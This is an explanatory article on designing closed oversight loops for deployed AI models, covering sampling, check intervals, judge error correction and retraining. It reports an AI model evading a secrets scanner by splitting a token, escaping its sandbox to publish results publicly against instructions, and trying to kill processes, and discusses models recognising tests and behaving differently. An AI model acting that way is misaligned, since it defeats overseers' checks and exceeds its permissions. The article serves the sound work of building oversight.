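# Periodic checks, rating thresholds and retraining: the design of closed-loop oversight for a deployed AI model

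## What a closed oversight loop is

A closed oversight loop is a way to keep an AI model up to standard after its release. An overseer samples the model's outputs in live use, rates them, and calls for retraining when the ratings fall below a set threshold. The retrained model then replaces the old one, and the sampling continues. The loop is closed because the ratings are used to change the model that produced the outputs. If a company only collected the ratings on a dashboard, the loop would be open.

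The *worker* is the deployed model. The *overseer* rates the worker's outputs and can call for retraining. It can be people, a second model, fixed rules, or some mixture of these. An *intercept* is an output that the overseer takes from live traffic to rate, and a *check* is one round of intercepting and rating a batch. A *judge* is a language model that does the rating.

### The steps and the settings

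1. Serve. The worker answers live requests.
2. Intercept. The overseer draws a batch of outputs from the traffic. It may hold them back until someone has rated them, or let them go and rate copies.
3. Rate. A rater scores each intercept. An output that scores below the *rating threshold* counts as bad.
4. Compare. The overseer sets the whole batch against the *trigger*, a rule such as "20 bad outputs in a check of 500".
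5. Decide. If the trigger has not fired, go back to step 1. If it has, choose a response: retrain, make a smaller repair, return to an earlier version, or do nothing because the alarm looks false.
6. Retrain. Engineers, or an automatic pipeline, train a candidate to replace the worker.
7. Test. The candidate goes through the *release gate*, the tests and approvals it must pass.
8. Release. A candidate that passes replaces the worker. One that fails goes back to step 6, and the old worker stays in service meanwhile.
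9. Repeat from step 1.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. The rating threshold applies to a single output, while the trigger applies to many ratings together. An overseer can be strict about one and lax about the other.

*AgentTune* (2026), which presents a toolkit for training AI agents that use software tools, contains about the smallest complete run of such a loop. A detector found six failures in a log of an agent's work, and the software turned them into training examples and retrained the model. The gate then compared the old and new models on six held-out cases. Accuracy rose from 0.33 (two of six) to 1.00 (all six), and the new version went into service. This shows that the parts connect, but six cases, all reconstructed from runs that had gone well, are very weak evidence that the new model was better.

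A designer has seven things to choose:

- the share of outputs checked, from a handful up to all of them
- the interval between checks, which limits how soon the overseer can notice anything
- the rater, who may be an expert, a user, a judge or a rule, each with its own price and its own mistakes
- the rating threshold
- the trigger
- the response to an alarm
- the release gate

A proposal can name every part of such a system, including a panel of overseer models and a human board above them, without specifying any of the seven settings. Nobody can then work out how long a fault would last, how often the system would raise false alarms, or what it would cost to run.

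### Control charts and continuous training

The statistical half of the idea comes from the control chart, which Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced in 1924 and elaborated on in a 1931 book, as SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure* recounts. Every manufacturing process varies a little. Shewhart's method quantifies that natural variation, sets limits around it, and treats a measurement outside the limits as a sign that the process itself has changed. A trigger likewise treats ratings outside a set limit as a sign that the worker's performance has changed.

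*Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003), a chapter of an American engineering handbook, distinguishes process control from lot inspection. Process control compares current results with past ones to check that nothing has degraded. Lot inspection examines enough items from a batch to ensure a stated quality. A closed oversight loop contains both. The periodic check compares the worker with its own performance when it was healthy, and the release gate inspects a candidate before anyone uses it.

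The retraining half comes from machine-learning operations, the engineering practice of running models in production, where it is called continuous training. Google Cloud's *MLOps* lists five occasions for retraining: on demand, on a schedule, when new data arrive, when performance drops, and when the distribution of the incoming data shifts. It also calls for comparing the new model with the current one before release. TensorFlow's *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes* (2021) gives a small example in which a program watches a storage folder, runs the model once enough new test images have arrived, evaluates the predictions, and uses a predefined performance threshold to decide whether to retrain.

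In a factory, a point outside Shewhart's limits sends an engineer to look for the cause. An automatic pipeline can skip that step and retrain as soon as an alarm is raised. Google Cloud keeps the step for one kind of problem. If the incoming data have the wrong format, the pipeline should stop so that people can investigate, and only a change in the statistical pattern of the values should lead to retraining.

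Google's guidance applies mainly to predictive models, where later events often show whether the model was right. If it predicted that a customer would leave, the customer either leaves or stays. A paragraph of advice about a refund has no comparable outcome to check, so someone has to judge it, which adds the cost of paying raters and the raters' errors to the loop.

### A rating can serve as an alarm or as training material

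One set of ratings is seldom ideal for both raising an alarm and retraining the worker. Detecting a rise in the share of bad outputs requires a random sample, a rating standard that stays the same from week to week, and a count of the good outputs as well as the bad. Training material has to show the worker what to do differently, so failures are more useful than successes, a varied sample is more useful than a random one, and corrections are more useful than scores.

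Airbnb's customer-support system uses ratings almost entirely for training. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 40 human support agents annotated more than 5,000 cases during their normal work. The agents compared two drafted replies, recorded whether they had used one, and marked which reference documents were relevant and which were missing. The models are retrained periodically, not in response to an alarm, and the time needed to update them fell from three months to weeks. Before training, a judge and a set of rules remove annotations that look unreliable, which excludes 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank documents and 34.5% for the model that writes the replies. This filter improved document retrieval and citations but left the helpfulness of the replies about the same. Discarding a third of the examples is sensible for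 training, but if an overseer did it before counting bad replies, the count would no longer be representative of the traffic.

The ratings that users volunteer have a similar problem. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe an assistant for NVIDIA's employees, run as a cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution that IBM devised for self-adjusting software. In three months users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. At the assistant's usual volume of some 2,000 distinct queries a week, that comes to roughly 2% of queries, but it would be a mistake to read 2% as the error rate: few users rate anything, and the dissatisfied ones rate more often. The complaints were still useful as training material. The team sorted them by cause and found 26 queries that had gone to the wrong specialist module, such as a question about vacation days in Canada that went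 to the module for public holidays. It then fine-tuned a small model to do the routing in place of one nearly ten times its size, with 96% accuracy. (Routing errors and badly rephrased queries, the two causes the team repaired, together made up less than a tenth of the complaints.)

At the Chinese online retailer JD.com, the same expert reviews determine when a model is retrained and supply the training material. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu et al., 2025) describes a model that analyses suspected fraud and presents its findings to senior experts. A new round of fine-tuning begins when the share of findings the experts accept, averaged over the last seven days, trends downward and falls 5% below its stable level after the previous update. The model is then trained on the experts' corrections, expanded into worked examples of reasoning. This happened twice in 90 days. The acceptance rate was 82% in the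 initial trial, settled at 86% after the first round of fine-tuning and peaked at 87% after the second.

This is a real loop with stated settings, which is rare, though the evidence that the retraining itself helped is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues read a seven-day upward slope after an update as progressive improvement. But a seven-day average takes seven days to fully reflect even an instant improvement, so the averaging alone could produce the slope. Operators could also add facts about new frauds to the system's knowledge base at any time, and there was no unretrained copy of the worker for comparison. Using the same ratings for monitoring and retraining creates another problem, because a worker trained on what its raters accept may learn to please them, making their ratings less reliable for detecting problems.

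### The running example

To make the trade-offs calculable, take an invented customer-support assistant with these numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Replies per day | 100,000 |
| Share of bad replies, healthy worker | 2% |
| Share of bad replies after a fault | 4% |
| Average time between faults | about 90 days |
| Cost of a bad reply | $0.50 |
| Cost of a human rating | $2 |
| Cost of a judge's rating | $0.01 |
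| Cost of a retrain | $20,000 |
| Duration of a retrain | 7 days |
| Size of a standard check | 500 replies |

A fault might be a changed refund policy that the worker has not learned. It doubles the share of bad replies until someone repairs it. A healthy worker sends 2,000 bad replies a day, which cost $1,000. A faulty one sends 4,000, so each day of a fault costs an extra $1,000. A standard check contains about 10 bad replies when the worker is healthy and about 20 after a fault, with some random variation. The check costs $1,000 with human raters, as much as a day of the fault, and $5 with a judge.

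The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. However short the delay, another 14,000 bad replies go out during the seven days of retraining, causing $7,000 of damage. In a *false alarm*, the trigger fires even though the worker has not got worse.

The example is harder than the real cases in one respect, because the invented assistant writes to customers directly and its owner pays for each rating. At JD.com and Airbnb, a person looks at the worker's output before acting on it. That person can catch a bad output, and the ratings come from work that somebody has to do anyway.

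### Which harms a loop can contain

A check of 500 replies covers 0.5% of a day's traffic. Holding those 500 back until someone has rated them would keep about 10 of that day's 2,000 bad replies from reaching customers. The loop therefore protects customers almost entirely by limiting how long a fault lasts. It does not prevent the first few thousand bad replies.

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when that is good enough. It calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Formally, let ρ be the largest difference any single decision can make to the total outcome, assuming good behaviour afterwards. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions between the newest data the model has trained on and its current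 decision. Then ρk bounds the damage the model can do before retraining catches up, and the stakes are low when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is for the total outcome over T decisions to fall short of a well-aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed average shortfall per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

In the running example, if detection takes two days and retraining takes seven, k is 900,000 replies. If a reply can cost at most $0.50, ρk is $450,000, the total cost if every reply in those nine days were bad. The actual fault costs $9,000 over that time because it spoils only an extra 2% of replies.

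But $0.50 is an average, while ρ is a maximum. Suppose one reply in a million discloses a customer's records, at a cost of $100,000. Such a reply would occur about once every ten days and add an average of $10,000 a day in costs, ten times the cost of all the ordinary bad replies from a healthy worker. A daily check of 500 replies has a 1 in 200 chance of including such a reply when it occurs, so no choice of trigger helps much.

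Christiano adds that the AI must be unable to corrupt its own training process or take control before retraining changes its behaviour. He also grants that low stakes per decision do not make a situation safe, because things can deteriorate in many small ways that humans fail to understand. A loop corrects only what its rater can recognise as bad, and Christiano assumes a perfect measure of quality when he argues that retraining suffices. The √T bound is a theorem only for convex losses, a well-behaved class of training problems that excludes neural networks. He gives reasons to expect something similar for them.

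A loop with a trigger also falls short of the continuous training described in the argument. The worker learns nothing between alarms, so a healthy worker's 2% rate of bad replies can persist indefinitely. If new faults keep arriving every 90 days and each causes as much loss as the last, total losses grow in proportion to time rather than to its square root.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues apply Christiano's condition to a hypothetical AI research agent inside an AI company. The agent is retrained every k steps, and the overseer evaluates every answer and action, whereas the running example samples one in 200. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument for a stable error rate fails when even a few errors can do great harm. They add a separate barrier for the one output that leaves the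 agent's sealed-off datacentre, a finished research report. A checking model debates the report's soundness several times, and the developers use the report only if it passes every time. Similarly, a person could approve any message from the support assistant that releases personal records before it is sent, and the loop could cover the rest.

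## How many outputs to check, and how often

The number of replies rated determines which failure rates an overseer can detect, but checking more often can also reveal new faults sooner. Checking 500 replies every day takes as much work as checking 3,500 once a week, and over a month both plans measure a steady failure rate equally well. With weekly checks, however, the average time between the start of a fault and the next check is three days longer than with daily checks.

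### What a sample can show

If a share p of the replies have some defect, the chance that n randomly drawn replies are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the defect at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This formula is useful for failures that a healthy worker never makes, such as quoting another customer's order. It is of little use for ordinary bad replies. A healthy worker gives a bad reply 2% of the time, so almost every check of 500 will contain at least one, and the overseer has to count them instead.

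| How often the failure occurs | Chance that a check of 500 contains one | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | about 300,000 |

The last column follows the *rule of three*: the number needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. Statisticians more often use the rule in reverse. If n replies contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05 at roughly that value of p. A clean check of 500 therefore leaves a rate of up to 0.6% possible at 95% confidence, or 600 failures a day in the running example. (The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, a check would come up clean less than one time in twenty.)

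At about 100,000 replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies happens about once a day. A daily check of 500 random replies catches one such failure about every 200 days, by which time about 200 have reached customers. Checking more or less often doesn't help if the total stays the same, because 500 replies a day for six days are no more likely to include a rare failure than 3,000 on one day. To catch these failures sooner, the overseer has to rate far more replies or select the ones more likely to contain failures.

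Another option would be to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting to observe any. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a method that would detect structure in a model as training adds it, then use that structure and a description of the expected inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. This is still a research aim, so nobody running a support assistant can use it yet.

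The accuracy of a measured failure rate depends mainly on how many replies are checked, not on their share of traffic. A random sample of 500 replies measures the failure rate about as accurately for a service with 10 million replies a day as for one with 100,000. If the true rate is 2%, the random error (one standard deviation) is about 0.6 percentage points in both cases, and halving it takes four times as many ratings. However, a rare failure reaches more people as traffic grows.

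A single reply can also be too small a unit to sample. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself. An overseer that sampled one action in 200 at random would sample both of two telltale steps only once in 40,000 cases. Sampling one whole session in 200 would include both steps once in 200 cases, though each session would take much longer to rate.

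### The best interval between checks

Reliability engineers have long studied equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, sets out the standard model, which goes back to work by Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan in the 1960s. In this model, checking more often costs more money but shortens the time a failure goes unnoticed.

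Let each check cost c, let faults arrive at an average rate of r a day, and let an undetected fault cost d a day. If the overseer checks every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it waits T/2 days on average, and undetected faults cost r·d·T/2 a day. The total is

cost per day = c/T + r·d·T/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the slope is zero, at c/T² = r·d/2, which gives

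T = √(2c/(r·d))

In the running example r is 1/90 and d is $1,000. With human raters c is $1,000, so the best interval is √180, or about 13 days, and checks and undetected faults each cost about $75 a day. With a judge c is $5, the best interval is about one day, and each cost is about $5 a day. The judge's check is 200 times cheaper, but the interval is only 14 times shorter because it varies with the square root of c. Daily checks by human raters would cost $1,000 a day, far more than the $75 a day lost to undetected faults at the 13-day interval.

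Checking twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total by only 25%. This is useful because a company usually has to guess r from a handful of past faults, and a guess four times too high or too low changes T by a factor of two.

The $7,000 of damage during retraining is the same at any interval, so it does not enter the calculation. The $20,000 retrain has a small effect, because each repair starts the wait for the next fault, and a company that finds faults sooner therefore pays for repairs more often. Nakagawa's fuller formula for the long-run cost per day includes replacements, and with this example's numbers it gives an interval of about 16 days.

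Nakagawa's model requires that the next check always finds the fault. A check of 500 replies can miss one, and if it missed half of them, the average wait would be one and a half intervals rather than half of one, and the best interval with human raters would fall to about 8 days. (*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that make mistakes and take time.)

The simple formula also treats faults as equally likely on any day. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* drops that assumption by letting the frequency of checks vary continuously. When the loss is proportional to the time a failure goes undetected, the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the current risk. Checks on ageing equipment therefore get closer together. In one of Nakagawa's examples, the first check comes after about 206 units of time, and the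 fourteenth only about 47 units after the thirteenth. A support assistant may well show the reverse pattern, with most of its faults just after a policy change or a new release. If the risk is nine times as high in the weeks after such a change, the overseer should check three times as often, or every four to five days with human raters.

The batch has stayed at 500 replies so far, but an overseer doesn't have to rate them all on one day. For the same $75 a day, it could rate about 37 replies daily. This would make it no easier to see the bad share double from 2% to 4%, since a day's sample would contain one or two bad replies instead of about one. But if a broken update made half of all replies bad, the first day's sample would contain about 18 bad ones, and the overseer wouldn't need to wait for the other 12 days. Unless each check has a large fixed cost, rating a few replies every day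 is better than occasionally rating a large batch.

### Fixed, random and targeted sampling

Periodic inspection is the most common policy in industry, according to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*. It is easy to staff, and on average it catches faults sooner than the same number of checks at random times. If checks came at completely random times, averaging one every T days, the average time from the start of a fault to the next check would be T days instead of T/2, because more faults start in the long gaps than in the short ones. In the running example, the best random schedule costs about $211 a day with human raters, compared with $149 for a regular one.

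If checks fall on regular dates, anyone involved may be able to prepare for them. One compromise is to divide the calendar into equal periods and check at a random moment in each. This raises the average wait for a check from half a period to 7/12 of one, or from 6.7 days to about 7.8. Sampling a small random share of all traffic, as in the daily trickle, avoids set dates.

Deciding which replies to check is separate from deciding when to check. If every reply has the same chance of selection, the share of bad replies in the sample is an unbiased estimate of their share in the traffic, but raters spend most of their time on good replies. *Targeted sampling* gives suspicious or high-stakes replies a greater chance of selection. It finds more failures for the same money, but the raw share of bad replies in the sample is no longer a reliable estimate of their share in the traffic.

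Weighting corrects this. Suppose a simple filter flags 5,000 of a day's 100,000 replies, for instance because the customer wrote back within the hour. Of these, 1,000 are bad, and the other 1,000 bad replies are among the remaining 95,000. The overseer rates 250 replies from each group and weights each bad one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a flagged bad reply counts 20 times and an unflagged one 380 times.

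| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the day's traffic | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Replies rated | 250 | 250 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 380 |
| Bad replies found, on average | 50 | 2.6 |
| Weight of each bad reply | 20 | 380 |
| Estimated bad replies in the traffic | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The raw figure is 53 bad replies in 500, or about 10.5%, and a trigger set at 20 bad replies would fire every day. The weighted figure is 2,000 in 100,000, which is the true rate of 2%. With these numbers, the weighted figure has the same random error as a simple random sample of 500, 0.6 percentage points, and the overseer gets about 53 failures for training instead of 10. Rating 85 flagged replies and 415 others would reduce the error to about 0.5 points but find only about 21 failures. The same sample can therefore be used for both measurement and training, as long as somebody records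 each reply's chance of selection.

The method works only if every reply has some chance of selection. An overseer that rated only flagged replies would learn nothing about the 1,000 bad ones outside the filter, and weighting could not correct for the omission. The complaints that NVIDIA's employees volunteered about their assistant can't be weighted either, because nobody knows how likely a dissatisfied user is to complain.

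A fixed filter can also stop working if the model it monitors learns what triggers it. OpenAI's model worked out what the scanner looked for and, in its own comments, described its steps as a way around it. Some random sampling outside the filter is the only way to detect this.

Targeted checks can catch rare, very costly failures that any affordable random sample would probably miss. For example, the rare disclosures of a customer's records cost an average of $10,000 a day. Suppose a simple rule can pick out the 1,000 replies a day that contain any personal data. A judge can rate all of them for $10 a day, and people can do it for $2,000. If the rule misses none of the dangerous replies, and the system holds back each selected reply until it has been rated, even the human raters are worth the $2,000 a day.

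### Checks that the worker can recognise

Some overseers send the worker prepared test questions instead of sampling live traffic. The ratings then measure only how the worker answers test questions. If the worker can tell these from customers' questions, it may behave differently with customers.

Suppose a fault raises a worker's rate of bad replies to customers from 2% to 4%, but the rate stays at 2% when the worker recognises a test, which it does 80% of the time. The overseer measures 2.4%, so the rate appears to have risen by a fifth when it has actually doubled. Checking a larger sample would make the 2.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

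In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading language models can tell evaluations from real use with accuracy well above chance, though not perfect. How much this recognition changes their behaviour varies a good deal between models and tests. A test can also mislead when the model doesn't recognise it, because prepared questions tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones, and they go out of date.

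The evaluations OpenAI ran before deploying its long-running model missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that appeared once staff began using it. In one case, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up in that situation. The older tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so this behaviour had no occasion to appear. OpenAI does not suggest that the model hid the tendency during testing. The company concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

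The remedy is to select live outputs at random after the worker has produced them. Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if any output may become a training example, and the worker can't predict which ones will be chosen afterwards, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that people rate and those they don't. A worker that behaves well on the rated cases must therefore behave well on the others. Christiano thinks the full version is more than most systems need, and he would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose the cases with a cryptographic random number generator.

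His argument is about training data, but it also applies to measurement. It rules out a systematic difference between checked and unchecked replies, but does not make rare failures more common in the sample, so the limits in the first table remain. The overseer also has to rate copies of the replies, or delay all replies equally, because a worker or customer in a long conversation might notice that only some replies arrive late.

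### What OpenAI reports about its coverage

After the incidents with the long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows each session's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. This is closer to continuous checking than to periodic sampling, and people review only the sessions that the monitor flags.

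OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which timed out before it could try. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

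The report doesn't state how many sessions the monitor covers or what share of all sessions they represent. Without the number, the rule of three cannot be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious failures from "none observed". If none were observed in 300 fully checked sessions, the rate could still be about 1%, whereas after 30,000 it could be at most about 0.01%. The replays show that the monitor recognises problems like the old ones, but they are a targeted sample of known failures and so cannot be used to estimate how much it would catch in ordinary use.

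### Very expensive checks, made rarely

Christiano argued that even a check that takes a lot of resources can be practical if it is done rarely. He made the point in a comment under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a forum post about how to build a safe and very capable AI. The discussion had turned to AI systems that propose improvements to themselves. A cautious overseer might demand that each improvement come with an explanation a person could understand, but an objector pointed out that the explanation could easily take more resources than the improvement itself. Christiano replied that the overseer need only demand an explanation with very small probability. At 1 in 10,000, an explanation could take 100 times the resources of the project and increase average resource use by just 1%.

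Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, also by Christiano, develops the same idea into a general form of supervision. Before each action, there is a small probability, say 0.001%, that the system consults a person. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. One person can then oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. The probability stays above zero because people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and because the system needs some real answers to learn how to predict the rest.

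The objector replied that even when nobody asks for an explanation, the AI must predict how the overseer would judge one, which could itself take a lot of computation. Christiano answered that an AI with a good plan can simply carry it out and prepare its arguments only if the overseer asks. It would have to look for decisive objections in advance, but it should do that anyway. He conceded that the scheme depends on whether an AI can justify good plans to its overseer. If the best plan would get a poor rating, the AI cannot choose it, however rarely anyone checks.

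In the running example, checking 0.001% of replies means checking one a day. A $500 expert review of that reply, covering the whole conversation and the customer's account, would add half a cent to the average cost of a reply. But the sample would be too small to work as an alarm. It would turn up a bad reply about every 50 days from a healthy worker and about every 25 days from a faulty one, so the overseer would need months to tell them apart.

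Christiano's argument applies to a system that takes possible checks into account when it acts. A support assistant that stays unchanged between retrains does not consider how likely it is to be checked, so making checks rare and thorough does not improve its replies. Thorough checks are still useful alongside a cheap daily check, because a year of them gives the company 365 carefully rated, randomly drawn replies to compare with the one-cent judge's ratings.

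## Rating the intercepted outputs, and what a rating costs

Judge models cost far less per rating than people but make more mistakes. When only 2% of replies are bad, wrongly flagging even a small share of the good ones distorts the count of bad replies.

### The kinds of rater

An expert can compare a reply with the refund policy and the customer's account, and notice when a polite, fluent answer is wrong. At $30 an hour, the $2 in the example pays for four minutes, so the expert will miss anything that takes longer to look up. Experts also make mistakes. If they catch 95% of bad replies and wrongly fail 1% of good ones, they will report a failure rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 2%.

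Customers rate replies for free, either by voting or through what they do next, such as writing back within the hour. They know whether the reply solved their problem, but they are less likely to report a mistake in their favour, such as a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

A fixed rule costs almost nothing per reply once a programmer has written it. It can check how long a reply is, whether it contains a forbidden phrase, or whether a refund exceeds the price of the order. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online shop in which a program checks every refund to the cent. The program can do this because the software that generates each task also computes the right outcome. Real customers' requests don't come with a computed outcome, and no simple rule can check whether a paragraph of advice answers the question.

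Small classifiers can check some things that rules cannot. An entailment model, for example, estimates whether one text follows from another, so it can compare a reply with a source document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tried one on answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. By itself, the model found 64% of the errors. When a program linked each claim to its evidence and looked for gaps and conflicts, the same model found 93%, about as many as a language-model judge, with a quarter fewer false complaints. But it failed on summaries, which reword their sources, flagging 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the correct ones. Support replies also reword company policy, so this classifier would probably need tuning before it could check them.

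A judge can read anything that fits into its input and apply a written standard to it. Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Kumar and colleagues list $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, their cheapest judge, and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A rating with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output would cost about a tenth of a cent with the first and one and a half cents with the second. (A judge that reasons at length before it answers costs more.)

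Judges' accuracy varies with the subject as well as the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had judges assess two models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answers removed, and compared their verdicts with the answer key. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, caught about 76% of the wrong maths answers and passed about 90% of the right ones. In engineering, it caught about 90% of the wrong answers but passed only half of the right ones.

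### What the judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues varied what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. One set of tests used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The tests measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of bad items the rater flags) and specificity (the share of good items it passes). Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

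In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its sources did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, since declining to guess looks sensible. Once the judge also had the sources, it flagged the reply, because one source gave a price range per square foot. Similarly, a judge without the current refund policy can't reliably recognise a reply based on the old one.

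Some additions made the ratings worse:

- A document belonging to a different question raised the false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An outdated policy might do the same.
- On news summaries, a judge with the article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When it also had a correct summary written by a person, it flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error.
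- On a set of factual questions, a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it saw the question too. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own opinion of the answer, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

A model answer did help on questions with only one right answer, so it would suit "How many days do I have to return this?" better than a request for advice.

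The judge also found 98% as many errors when given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, 11% of the text, as it did with the whole source, though it made slightly more false complaints. Requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Both results come from single runs with one judge, but the changes are easy to try.

### How rating errors distort the count

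Suppose the example's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.875, better than most of the judges above. If it rated a whole day's traffic, the counts would be:

| | Healthy worker | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 3,200 of 4,000 |
| Good replies flagged | 4,900 of 98,000 | 4,800 of 96,000 |
| Share of all replies flagged | 6.5% | 8.0% |
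| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 40% |

The number of bad replies has doubled, but the number of flags has risen by less than a quarter. In the healthy state, the judge passes 95% of good replies, yet three in four flags are wrong because there are 49 good replies for every bad one.

In a check of 500 replies, the judge flags about 33 from a healthy worker and 40 from a faulty one, with a random variation of more than five either way. It would have to rate about 2,800 replies to tell the two apart as reliably as people can with 500. At one cent each, those ratings cost $28, compared with $1,000 for the human ones. A larger sample is therefore a cheap way to compensate for the judge's random errors, but not its systematic ones.

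### Correcting the flagged rate

If both error rates are known, the true rate follows from the flagged rate. Flags come from bad replies that the judge catches and good replies that it wrongly fails:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction gives (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2% and (0.080 − 0.05)/0.75 = 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

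Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. People rate a calibration sample, which the judge rates as well, and the comparison gives estimates of the two error rates. (Lee and colleagues and Fiedler define sensitivity by correct answers, so the two terms are the other way round in their papers.) The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

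[f(1 − f)/n + b²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − b)²·c(1 − c)/m₂] / (s + c − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n replies, b is the true bad rate, s and c are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration sample. The first term shrinks as the judge rates more replies. The other two shrink only as people do.

When b is 2%, the third term matters most. Even if people calibrate the specificity on 500 good replies, the corrected rate has a random error of at least 1.3 percentage points, however many replies the judge rates. If people rated 500 random replies without the judge, the error would be 0.6 points. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the correction beats human ratings alone only if the judge's specificity is above about 99%.

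Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Calibrated judging didn't beat using the same human ratings directly for any of the seven, though it did for a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark. The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide can be good enough for ranking models that differ a lot, but not for distinguishing 2% bad replies from 4%.

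To raise an alarm, however, the overseer needs only evidence that the rate has changed. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the overseer can compare today's measured rate of 8.0% with the usual 6.5% without estimating the true rate.

### When the error rates change

Suppose the worker starts writing in a slightly different style, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The worker's replies are no worse, but the judge now flags 8.5% of them. A correction that still assumes a specificity of 0.95 gives an estimated bad rate of 4.6%, which looks like a serious fault in the worker.

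The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the refund policy changes, but the worker keeps following the old one and nobody gives the judge the new one. The share of bad replies rises to 4%, but the judge flags none of the additional ones because they match the old policy. It still correctly flags 1.6% of all replies, and it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, which are now slightly fewer. The flagged rate therefore falls from 6.5% to 6.4%, and no trigger based on this judge's flags could detect the fault.

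Fiedler shows how large the correction's error can be with real models. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied the correction to both models, as a company might do to save on human ratings. The corrected ratings put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected ratings were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 13 points behind.

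A retrained worker may likewise make different mistakes from its predecessor. If the overseer assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both, it could rate the worse one higher. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and reporting them with confidence intervals. A judge's error rates can also change over time even if the worker stays the same.

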